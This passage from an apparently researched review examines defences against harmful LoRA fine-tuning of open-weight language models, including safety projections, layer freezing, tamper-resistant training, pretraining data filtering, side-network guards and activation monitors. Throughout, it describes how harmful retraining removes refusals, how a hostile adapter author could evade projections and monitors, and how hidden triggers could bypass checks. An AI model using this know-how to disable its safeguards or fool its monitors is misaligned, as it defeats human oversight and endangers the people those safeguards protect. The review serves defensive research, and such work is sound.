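The safety test was fairly easy in one respect, because its requests came from AdvBench, which also supplied the harmful prompts for U, although the researchers kept the two sets separate. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* with a different harmless training set, but also used AdvBench. On Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe answers rose from 1.4% to 25.5% with LoRA, 11.0% with Safe LoRA and 8.1% with SaLoRA. On Llama 2 7B, both projection methods kept the rate at zero.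 Neither study trained SaLoRA on deliberately harmful data.

### Protecting inputs

A projection can also go on the other side of the update, where it changes what the adapter receives. GuardSpace, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) present in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, does this with a matrix P:

W + BAP.

To build P, the researchers run sample harmful prompts through the base model and collect the inputs to a layer as the columns of a matrix X. P keeps only the part of an input that is orthogonal to every column of X, so PX = 0 and the adapter adds nothing on those prompts. For example, if all the sampled inputs lay along the first axis, P would change an input of (3, 0) to (0, 0) and an input of (3, 2) to (0, 2) before it reached the adapter.

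This limit is in one way stronger than protecting outputs, because it holds across layers. On a sampled prompt, the first adapted layer produces the same output as before, so each later layer also receives its original input. This holds at least until the model starts writing and its own words become new inputs. For harmful prompts outside the sample, the protection depends on how closely they resemble the sampled ones.

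The guarantee may also be inexact for the sampled prompts. A layer that takes in 4,096 numbers has no unused directions once the prompts supply 4,096 independent inputs, and 520 prompts of ten words each could supply more than that. The software presumably has to treat very weak directions as unused, so a small part of each harmful prompt would still pass through the update.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on school maths problems mixed with varying shares of harmful examples. When 20% of the examples were harmful, the model gave unsafe answers to 60.0% of harmful requests with LoRA, 40.8% with Safe LoRA and 2.4% with GuardSpace. The next-lowest rate after GuardSpace was 20.8%, with AsFT, which penalises movement in directions it identifies as harmful. Maths accuracy was almost the same with GuardSpace (24.4%) as with LoRA (24.6%).

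When 10% of the training data was harmful, GuardSpace also kept unsafe answers to about 3% on Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's maths accuracy fell from 77.2% before training to 70.2% after, but ordinary LoRA did no better.

GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the parts of the base weights that matter least on harmful prompts, but most of the protection came from P. Unsafe answers on Llama 2 7B rose from 3.6% to 52.0% without P, but only to 5.2% without those starting values. The unsafe share also depended on the number of sampled prompts. It was 24.8% with 120 prompts and settled at 4% to 6% with more than about 220.

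### Shrinking suspicious changes

CSULoRA, from Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, works on a finished adapter and never removes a direction outright. Like Safe LoRA, it compares an aligned model with its raw version, but it finds leading directions for both the inputs and the outputs of each matrix. It leaves alone the part of an update that fits both sets and shrinks each remaining part by the factor

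1 / (1 + E_part / E_ref),

where E is the sum of the squared entries. E_ref is E for the part that fits both sets, plus 5% of the update's total. Suppose the total is 4 and there is only one other part. If that part accounts for 1, E_ref is 3.2 and the part keeps 76% of its size. If it accounts for 3, E_ref is 1.2 and it keeps only 29%. The more of an update lies outside the aligned directions, the harder CSULoRA shrinks it.

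The experiments used 19,000 harmless examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. Few other experiments compare several methods on the same harmful data.

| Version | Llama 3.2 3B: attack success | Llama 3.2 3B: instructions followed | Gemma 3 4B: attack success | Gemma 3 4B: instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
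| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

Safe LoRA worked well on Gemma but not at all on Llama, and SaLoRA failed on both. The test may be partly unfair to SaLoRA, since Marchenko Breneur and colleagues gave it 64 safety samples and its inventors used about 300. GuardSpace's results show how much the number of samples can matter, at least for that method. The comparison also used a single random seed and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Even so, a method that needs the right number of prompts or the right threshold for each model is a poor basis for a universal rule. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe CSULoRA as a practical correction, not a formal guarantee of safe behaviour.

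### Are there separate directions for safety?

All these methods assume that some directions matter much more for safety than for other abilities. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They took the leading directions of the change made by safety training, much as Safe LoRA does, and checked what happened when they kept or removed an update's component along those directions.

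When the researchers kept only that component, training on maths improved maths more than it did with random directions, but training on harmful data also did more harm. They then trained models on maths data in which 20% of the examples were harmful and removed the component instead, which reduced both harmfulness and maths accuracy. Removing it lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. Any change along the chosen directions seems to have a large effect, whether good or bad.

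This is hard to reconcile with CSULoRA's results, where the adapters lost nearly all their harmfulness and kept much of their skill. The harmful part of an update may be more fragile than the useful part, so that almost any shrinking removes it first. Testing this requires a control that shrinks the whole update by the same amount, regardless of direction.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such a control in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, using a projection modelled on Safe LoRA and adapters for Llama 3.1 8B trained on harmful examples. The projection restored refusals better than simply shrinking the update when the training was ordinary, but no better against two kinds of training designed to evade a related repair. So the projection's directions carry some information about safety, but an adapter's author who knows about this kind of repair can apparently make that information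 useless.

### Freezing parts of the model

Freezing is a cruder limit that stops training from changing selected parts of the model. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) reports that, when a model was trained on harmless data, freezing the neurons most important for safety protected it only if more than half of those neurons were frozen and the training set had just 10 examples. This may be because training builds new routes around the frozen neurons.

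Lee and colleagues found evidence for such routes by freezing whole layers. They first fine-tuned six chat models on up to 100 harmful examples, then copied the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. Refusals returned at a consistent depth in each model. If refusal depended on the layers up to that depth, freezing them should have preserved it, but it did not.

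Freezing layers didn't preserve refusals in any of the six models when they were trained on 100 harmful examples. Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% to 96% of harmful requests before training and at most 1% afterwards, even with 18 of its 32 layers frozen. The depth at which copying restored refusals moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, above the frozen layers, because the training had disabled refusal in a different part of the model.

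Freezing had some effect. Across the six models, the share of answers that contained no stock refusal but that a guard model still judged safe rose from 7% to 30%, and many of these included a legal or ethical warning. Two OLMo models also kept between 33% and 96% of their refusals when only the last one or two layers were trained. However, training only the first four layers reduced refusals to 32% or less in every model.

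The results were much better for small amounts of harmful data. On Llama, freezing still worked with 10 harmful examples but failed with 25. When 5% of a mixed set of 100 examples were harmful, refusals stayed at 74% to 92% and the adapter still learned its task. At 15%, refusals fell to between 8% and 14%. This protection would help a hospital with a few bad records in its training data, but a hostile author can get around it by adding more harmful examples.

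### Screening an adapter by its weights

A platform could also inspect an adapter before loading it and reject it if it looks dangerous, without running the model on test prompts. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B to test whether harmful training could be detected from their weights.

For each adapter, Paul calculated the singular values of BA in every layer and measured how closely the update's main directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A simple statistical classifier used these measurements to estimate the probability that an adapter had drifted from healthy behaviour. It made no mistakes on 11 adapters held back for testing. Across 24 adapters, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

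That correlation is less impressive than it looks. Nearly all the estimates were close to 0 or 1, so they separated the adapters into two groups but gave little information about which members of a group were worse. Paul also trained the two groups differently. The healthy adapters learned from good answers through ordinary fine-tuning, while most of the others were trained with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reversed so that the worse answer was preferred. The classifier may therefore have partly detected the training method.

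It also flagged adapters trained to be unhelpful, which answered 15.3% of harmful requests, only slightly more than the 11.2% that healthy adapters answered. Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers answered 26.6%.

The classifier failed completely on adapters that Paul had made from steering vectors, rating every one of them healthier than every adapter trained on reversed preferences. The steering-vector adapters made the model write gibberish, so the classifier may not fail in this way on working adapters made by other methods. Paul lists other limits, including the use of a single base model and the lack of adapters that had gone wrong by accident. None of the 38 adapters was medical or legal, so a platform couldn't tell from these results how often the screen would reject a legitimate specialist adapter.

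Lee and colleagues used 75 harmless adapters to calibrate a different detector, meant to warn when a repair that removes the two strongest directions of an update would fail to restore refusals. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless adapters, it caught only 3 of 14 failures. Ten of the 11 it missed came from ordinary harmful training, with no attempt to evade the repair.

### Who applies the limit

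SaLoRA and GuardSpace act during training, so as designed they depend on whoever trains the adapter to use them. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA act on finished adapters, so a platform can apply them to adapters trained by strangers.

A platform could also enforce the other projections itself by multiplying B by I − UUᵀ, or A by P, when it loads the file, and the adapter's author couldn't prevent this. The first calculation takes about 4 million multiplications per matrix for a rank-16 adapter with a width of 4,096 and 32 protected directions, which is trivial for a modern computer. But an adapter trained without the projection may lose some skill when the platform applies it. The SaLoRA and GuardSpace experiments measured skill only with the projection in place throughout training.

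Enforcing the limits at loading also doesn't stop an adapter's author from learning which directions the platform protects and training the adapter to do harm through the others. Hsu and colleagues warn that their method's openness could allow attackers to adapt to it. The harmful examples in the GuardSpace and CSULoRA tests came from existing datasets and weren't designed to get around the projection, so the low rates in those tests don't show how well the methods would work against such an author.

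The trials used tasks such as maths, summaries and sorting news, which rarely require a model to answer anything it would otherwise refuse, but a medical adapter may need to change how the model responds to a question about lethal doses. If U contains the model's general refusal direction, the adapter can't reduce refusal along it for any request, including a clinician's. Tan and colleagues' chemistry adapter worked by shifting the model away from refusal on chemistry questions, so it would lose much of its effect under this limit.

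Protecting inputs might avoid this problem, because the owner of the base model could build P from requests that no profession should answer and leave out those that a doctor or chemist might legitimately make. The adapter could then change the model's answers about lethal doses but not about planning a massacre. This would work only if the two kinds of request produced sufficiently different activations. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping regions, and the overlap is probably even greater between a clinician's question about a lethal dose and a poisoner's.

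## Tests of base models hardened against retraining

Someone who downloads the whole model can skip a projection, so a limit on that person has to be in the base weights and survive any adapter they train. SpecDef, described above, tries to do this by making training unstable. Most other methods leave the model trainable but try to limit what harmful training can achieve or how much dangerous knowledge it can recover.

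### Hardening a finished model

One approach is to rehearse the attack. The developer retrains a copy of the model on harmful examples, measures the damage, and adjusts the original weights so that the same retraining would do less. Over many rounds, this minimises

ordinary training loss(θ) + λ × penalty(θ′),

where θ stands for the weights the developer will release, θ′ for the same weights after the simulated retraining, and λ for the importance of the rehearsal. In a method called Booster, the penalty is the progress that one simulated step makes. If the error on harmful answers would fall from 3.0 to 2.4, the penalty is 0.6, and training looks for weights from which the step would gain less. An early rehearsal method, MLAC, dates from 2023. TAR, which appeared in the theory section, simulates several steps and trains the model to remain safe after them.

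Another approach disrupts the internal representations that harmful tasks need. Circuit breaking, from 2024, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text become perpendicular to what they were, while its activations on harmless text stay the same. If an activation changes from (4, 0) to (0, 4), a later layer that reads the first number gets zero, but further training can teach that layer to read the second number. Circuit breaking trains the model through LoRA adapters, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Ignorance*. Its change to the weights therefore has low rank, and another adapter of the same rank could cancel it exactly.

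Some developers accept that they can't prevent harmful training, so they try to make it ruin the model. CTRAP simulates a step of harmful training and trains the model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message after such a step. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that unlearning this behavior also damages its ability to follow instructions.

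### What TamperBench found

For several years these methods were hard to compare, because each paper used its own attacks, safety tests and measures of general ability. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that defence papers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defences lasted several hundred steps when outside researchers tested them.

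TamperBench applies the same tests to every model. Hossain and colleagues used it to test 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, against nine kinds of tampering. Four came from doing both harmless and harmful training in two ways, with LoRA and by retraining all the weights. Another was harmful training in a different language, and three combined harmful training with different jailbreak techniques, which are ways of wording a request to get past refusals. The last altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

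A judge model scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the tested model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. For each kind of retraining, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and reported the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the most harmful result could come from a model too damaged to be useful. In one case, full retraining cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%.

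The table gives the average harmfulness score across the 21 models for the six kinds of harmful retraining.

| Harmful retraining | Weights trained | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| With a jailbreak based on competing objectives | LoRA | 0.84 |
| Plain | All | 0.82 |
| Plain | LoRA | 0.81 |
| With a hidden trigger | LoRA | 0.79 |
| In another language | All | 0.76 |
| With a jailbreak based on style | LoRA | 0.76 |

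Adapters were as dangerous as full retraining, and the most harmful method used LoRA. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Some of the smallest models scored lower than larger ones, mainly because their harmful answers were less specific and convincing rather than because they refused much more often. In a smaller trial, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 after harmful LoRA training, while the 8-billion-weight version scored 0.83.

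TAR held up best of the five hardened models. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary Llama 3 8B's, and after harmful tampering it still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. But TAR had also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any tampering, partly because the model often did not use the requested answer format. CRL, which changes how the model represents harmful prompts, reduced the average score after harmless training from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average after harmful training.

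The size of TAR's advantage depends on the judge. After harmful tampering, a second automated judge gave TAR an average score of 0.41 and the ordinary model 0.76. By either judge's scores, people who wanted a useful model would have little reason to choose TAR.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune left the average score after harmful tampering within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10%, and the models were still harmful after tampering.

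The defences did better against a much weaker attack, a short LoRA run in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. After the researchers tuned Booster for this attack, it cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the raw version of Llama 3 8B. Against the full LoRA attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every tuned defence they tried. Booster might therefore help on some models when a few harmful examples get into the training data by accident.

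### Why protection erodes

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examines fifteen defences and offers an explanation for these failures. It argues that each defence prepares for a limited version of the attacker. Some keep the model safe against small changes to its released weights, and others against a short simulated attack. Some remove information from the representations that exist when the defence is applied, and the self-destructive methods link harmful learning to general ability. But nothing maintains these properties after release, so someone who keeps training can move the weights outside the protected region or past the last simulated step. The distance guarantees in the theory section had the same weakness.

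The researchers tested this by training for longer. They applied six defences to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights, then trained LoRA adapters on harmful examples for three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps. They did this at three learning rates, for 72 runs on defended models, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during training.

All 72 runs made the model more harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372, and the smallest increase was 0.022. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so some of these defences barely delayed the damage.

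Models retrained to be harmful often remained useful. With a defence called Vaccine on Llama 2 7B, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate, while accuracy on general questions improved from 45.1% to 53.7%. With CTRAP on Zephyr 7B, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and accuracy fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, so the collapse that CTRAP is designed to cause was mild.

VAA, which trains for safety while perturbing the weights, was the main exception. On Zephyr, it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, but the model started with 42.5% accuracy, compared with 66.4% without the defence. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness reached 0.363 before falling to 0.241, and accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, which would leave an attacker with a model of little use.

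The study ran each combination only once, on a single set of harmful data, and none of the six defences removes information from representations. The study also didn't retrain all the weights, but that matters less for swappable adapters, since LoRA alone defeated most of the defences. Training lasted only three passes, so VAA's success on Zephyr might not hold under longer training.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

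TamperBench tested defences that train a model to refuse. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its pretraining data. An adapter that removes refusals would then expose much less of that knowledge, and its author would have to teach the model the subject from scratch.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In the other, a small classifier checked the flagged documents during the final stage of training, and those it classified as safe were put back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered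 one on tests of general ability.

The filtered models resisted retraining on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the longest runs in the study. They withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the comparison methods, which harden a finished model. The result averages two LoRA runs and two runs that retrained all the weights, so it doesn't show whether adapters were easier to resist than full retraining. Training on harmless text didn't restore the filtered models' biothreat knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

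Other studies also found that filtering withstands retraining better than unlearning does. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, then retrained all its weights until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. This took 13 million tokens of biology after unlearning with RMU, and 85 to 92 million after filtering, depending on how strict the filter was.

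Filters make mistakes, such as missing biology in an article about farming. Shilov and colleagues therefore developed an alternative, SGTM, which reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as biology can change only that part, and the developer sets its weights to zero before release. Unlabelled biology text also tends to change the reserved part, so a labelling error does less damage than with a filter. SGTM withstood 92 million tokens of retraining, the same as the strict filter, but slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%.

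Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion weights, their best version needed 13 times as much retraining as RMU to match an unfiltered model on medical text. They also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows little about. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it refused general questions about as often. A model trained on text with whole documents removed had trouble telling medical questions from general ones.

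*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tests the newest method, which filters medical documents out of pretraining but uses some of them every 50 steps to make the model's predictions worse. A model with about 1 billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to match an unfiltered model's predictions, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest.

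Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. It is also far below the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' study, but the two figures measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when their model matched an unfiltered one at predicting medical journal articles. The unfiltered model had learned mostly from educational web pages, so some of the filtered model's recovery may have come from learning how journal articles are written. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested whether their model could answer biology questions. Neither figure measures how long a filtered model of the size people now use would resist retraining.

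### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested models on them with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with a passage. An adapter's author may therefore not need to teach the model everything if the software running the model can search for documents.

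O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts because only a small share of documents contain them, while tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests need no special knowledge. In their tests of another group's models, filtering out harmful text didn't consistently improve resistance to retraining. So filtering might keep a model from explaining how to alter a virus, but it can't be expected to stop an adapter from making the model bully a patient or help a client deceive a court.

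Gaps in a base model's knowledge can also weaken adapters built for professionals. If the base model's training data left out toxins, a medical adapter would have to supply that knowledge itself, and a small adapter might do so badly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider who keeps the weights private could give trusted users access to a database of the missing material. Alternatively, a developer who uses SGTM ends training with two versions of the model, one with the reserved part and one without. A vaccine researcher could use the full version on the provider's servers while everyone else downloads the other.

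### The case for raising the cost

Few defenders promise that a hardened model will stay safe forever. Glarou and Jaggi aim to make the unwanted subject harder to learn while preserving useful abilities. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), developers increasingly combine safeguards during training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less harm.

These defences have the strongest evidence for preventing accidents. The effects of filtering survived harmless training, CRL made such training somewhat less damaging, and Booster greatly reduced the effect of a few harmful examples on one model. A defence that fails against a determined attacker could therefore still be worth having, provided it doesn't ruin the model.

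The argument about cost is less certain. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of harmful training can probably run thousands more for little extra money. They think getting good data is the more likely obstacle. The dataset for their retraining tests and its evaluations cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need. This obstacle applies mainly to filtered models, because an adapter that only removes refusals doesn't have to add any scientific knowledge.

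Swappable adapters weaken the argument further, because only the first person to defeat a model's hardening needs the data, skill and computing time to train an adapter. Others can then load the same file onto their own copies of the model.

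## Tests of checks that run beside the adapter

A company that runs the model on its own servers can put the limit in a separate component, so it doesn't need base weights that withstand retraining. A domain adapter can't rewrite that component because the adapter changes only the main model's matrices. The component is usually a guard model. A guard as large as the main model roughly doubles the computation, so researchers have built checks that need less computation because they reuse the main model's activations. But an adapter that changes those activations may also make the check give wrong results.

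### A side network that reads the base model

*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple, 2025) introduces a small network that runs alongside the base model. It reads the base model's activations at every layer without changing what the base model computes. The version that classified best is a much narrower copy of the base model, which the researchers first trained to imitate the original.

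One use of the side network is to classify text as safe or unsafe. The researchers measured how well it does this by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random unsafe text as more dangerous than a random safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The table gives results with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model.

| Classifier | Hate speech | Unsafe requests | Unsafe answers | Errors in summaries |
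|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model asked to judge the text | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Separate guard, 25 million weights | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Side network | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate guard, 7 billion weights | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The side network added less than 1% to the computation, while the large guard added 100%. The large guard was slightly more accurate with Mistral and Gemma as base models. With an AUC of 0.93, the side network would still score the safe answer as more dangerous than the unsafe one in about 7% of pairs, so it can't enforce a universal rule without mistakes.

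The side network can also change what the model writes. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Krishna and colleagues mix two sets of scores:

softmax(λ × base scores + (1 − λ) × side network's scores).

At λ = 1 only the base model's scores determine the output, and at λ = 0 only the side network's scores do. In the targeted version, a classifier first labels each request safe or unsafe. λ stays at 1 for requests labeled safe, and the side network takes over for the rest.

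The researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with no explicit safety training, so they could measure what the side network added. They compared it with an ordinary safety LoRA and with a variant that retrains a copy of the base model's last two layers. StrongREJECT measures how much a model helps with harmful requests, and MT-Bench measures its conversation quality.

| Version | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | Safe answers on JailbreakBench | MT-Bench |
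|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B alone | 0.58 | 15% | 7.07 |
| Safety LoRA, always on | 0.04 | 66% | 6.37 |
| Side network, for flagged requests | 0.04 | 74% | 6.89 |
| Copied layers, for flagged requests | 0.11 | 55% | 7.07 |

The side network cut the StrongREJECT score by 93% and kept about 98% of the MT-Bench score, while the safety LoRA kept 90%. Some of the safety gain may come from poor writing, because StrongREJECT also gives low scores to unhelpful answers. When the side network ran on every request, MT-Bench scores fell quickly once its share of the mixture passed 60%. Running it only on flagged requests limits any loss of quality to those requests, but in a hospital they could include many legitimate questions about overdoses.

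The experiment shows that a component outside the base model can supply nearly all of a system's refusals, but not how well the component would support a base model that already has safety training. Krishna and colleagues also combined at most two modules, both for safety.

### Safety adapters with and without a gate

*CLEAR* (2026) uses a LoRA for safety and adjusts its strength for each request. With the notation used above, an adapted layer computes

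(W + gBA)x,

where g lies between 0 and 1. A small network called a gate sets g from the base model's activations on the prompt, with the safety adapter switched off, and g then stays fixed for the whole answer. The researchers trained the gate on harmful and harmless requests, including harmless ones that look suspicious. They trained the adapter only on harmful requests paired with safe replies.

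On Llama 3 8B, the gated safety LoRA lowered the attack success rate on the HarmBench test from 32.3% to 0.5%. An ungated safety LoRA lowered it to zero but reduced accuracy on school maths problems from 75.1% to 66.7%, while the gated version kept it at 73.5%. On MMLU, a broad exam, the gated version's accuracy fell from 66.8% to 63.6%, slightly lower than with the ungated LoRA, presumably because the gate stayed partly open on some questions. On Gemma 2 2B, needless refusals doubled from 4.8% to 9.6%. The paper also warns that a harmful request with a low gate score can bypass the safety adapter.

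A gate may not always be necessary. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained ungated safety LoRAs on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe replies and no general data. On Llama 3.1 8B, the LoRA reduced the attack success rate on one test from 18.3% to 0.5%, while retraining all the weights on the same data reduced it only to 9.3%. With the LoRA, MMLU accuracy fell only from 54.5% to 53.5%. The LoRA was less effective on Qwen2.5-7B, where the attack success rate fell from 40.1% to 7.8%.

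Mou and colleagues also added new kinds of jailbreak to the training in three rounds, as a company might when it discovers new attacks. The attack success rate on the Llama model fell to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, with little loss of general ability. They attribute the small loss to the direction of the safety update, which was largely at right angles to the main directions of the base weights and so interfered little with existing skills.

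But a safety update that is perpendicular to the base weights isn't necessarily perpendicular to a domain adapter's update. Both updates add to the same output, so a domain adapter can undo the effect of a safety LoRA even though the two are separate files. In the toy model above, suppose the safety adapter raises a harmful request's refusal score from 4 to 9. A domain adapter that accidentally lowers the score by 6 leaves it at 3, and the model still refuses. An author who expects the safety adapter can train a domain adapter that lowers the score by 10, to -1, and the model then answers.

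### When a domain adapter is loaded too

Neither the Apple researchers nor the other two groups tested their safety components with a medical, legal or fiction adapter loaded, so the components' behaviour with one can only be inferred. The closest evidence is from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), which tested simpler monitors. Each was a linear classifier that read the activations at one layer of Gemma 2 2B or Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained the monitors on the base model, froze them, and measured their AUC again with rank-16 adapters loaded.

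In 43% of cases the AUC fell by at least 0.05, and in 14% it fell below 0.70, Duan's cutoff for a usable monitor. Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the update itself causes the problem, not the way the software loads it. Compressing the base model without an adapter caused a drop of at least 0.05 in only about 2% of cases.

Monitors for private information were the most fragile. Across all the changes Duan tried, including compression, 57% of these monitors had a large drop, compared with 36% of monitors for harmful requests and 8% of those for refusal. This is a problem for a hospital that wants to monitor confidentiality, although Duan suggests that part of the damage came from adapters trained to rewrite private data.

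The adapted model's activations usually still contained the information the monitors needed. Duan retrained some of the monitors on these activations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. Another repair needs no labelled examples. An operator runs the same prompts through the base and adapted models, finds a matrix that maps the adapted model's activations to the base model's, and gives the mapped activations to the original monitor. This fixed all 111 failing cases in a targeted test, though a case counted as fixed if the monitor regained half of its lost AUC or reached an AUC of 0.70.

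A platform could apply this repair to every new adapter. But Duan's adapters came from ordinary training, and a hostile author could train one to make the activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. A mapping based on ordinary prompts might not correct that. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that tools that break activations down into recognisable features can miss much of what an adapter adds if they were trained only on a base model.

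The operator could run the base model separately without the domain adapter and give the check those unaltered activations. CLEAR already switches off its safety adapter when it computes the gate, and an operator could switch off the domain adapter then too. This extra pass over the prompt would take little compute for short requests. But the check would miss an adapter that gives a harmful answer to an innocent request, for example when a hidden phrase triggers it.

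To catch those cases, the clean model must also read the answer. That takes about as much computation as a full-size guard, so the side network loses most of its computational advantage, though the operator still needs only one large model in memory. When the check finds a problem, the operator can send a fixed refusal or the base model's own answer, and the domain adapter can't affect either. None of these studies tested this arrangement, so its accuracy is unknown.

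### Mixing scores gives no limit

Because classifiers make mistakes, an operator might instead try to limit the adapter by mixing its output with the base model's, though this doesn't cap the probability of an unwanted token. Apple's formula could do the mixing, with the adapted model in place of the side network.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The base model gives the unwanted one a probability of 0.1%, and the adapted model gives it 99.9999%. The odds of the unwanted token are then 1 to 999 under the base model and 999,999 to 1 under the adapted model. Equal mixing of the scores multiplies the two odds and takes the square root:

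√(999,999 / 999) ≈ 31.6.

Odds of 31.6 to 1 equal a probability of about 97%. If the base model is given more weight, the adapter can offset that with a more extreme score. Averaging the probabilities instead of the scores gives 50%, which is still 500 times the base model's probability.

### Capping the probability of a whole answer

A cap on the ratio between the two models does limit harm. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives a whole answer y to a particular prompt, and q(y) the probability that the final system gives it. If the software ensures that

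q(y) ≤ k × p(y)

for every possible answer, then adding up over all the harmful answers gives

q(harm) ≤ k × p(harm).

With k = 10, a harm that the base model would cause once in 10,000 answers can happen at most once in 1,000. This holds for any adapter, and nobody has to list the harmful answers in advance.

A cap on each token is much weaker than the same cap on the whole answer, because the factors multiply. Over 500 tokens, a cap of 1.1 per token allows a total factor of 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰, which is effectively no limit. To keep the total factor at 10, the cap on each token would have to be about 1.0046.

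The bound depends on the base model's behaviour on the same prompt. If a jailbreak makes the base model answer a harmful request every time, a limit of ten times that probability excludes nothing. The risk also accumulates over many requests. If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a thousand independent answers have a 63% chance of including at least one that is harmful.

For professional adapters, the cap also restricts the changes the operator wants. Llama 3.1 8B answered 3.6% of the expert chemistry questions described earlier, and Tan and colleagues' adapter raised this to 92.8%. If we treat those shares as probabilities, a tenfold cap would allow at most 36%. Reaching 92.8% would require a k of about 26, and the 1 in 10,000 risk could then rise to about 1 in 385. The operator could use a larger k for chemistry questions alone, but would need a classifier to recognise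 them.

### Published methods with guarantees

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a practical way to enforce such a cap. The software picks one of several models at random and has it write an answer. It then calculates how likely each model was to give that answer, and accepts it with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities),

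where s is the number of models the operator assumes to be safe. If the software rejects R answers in a row, it declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of harm is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

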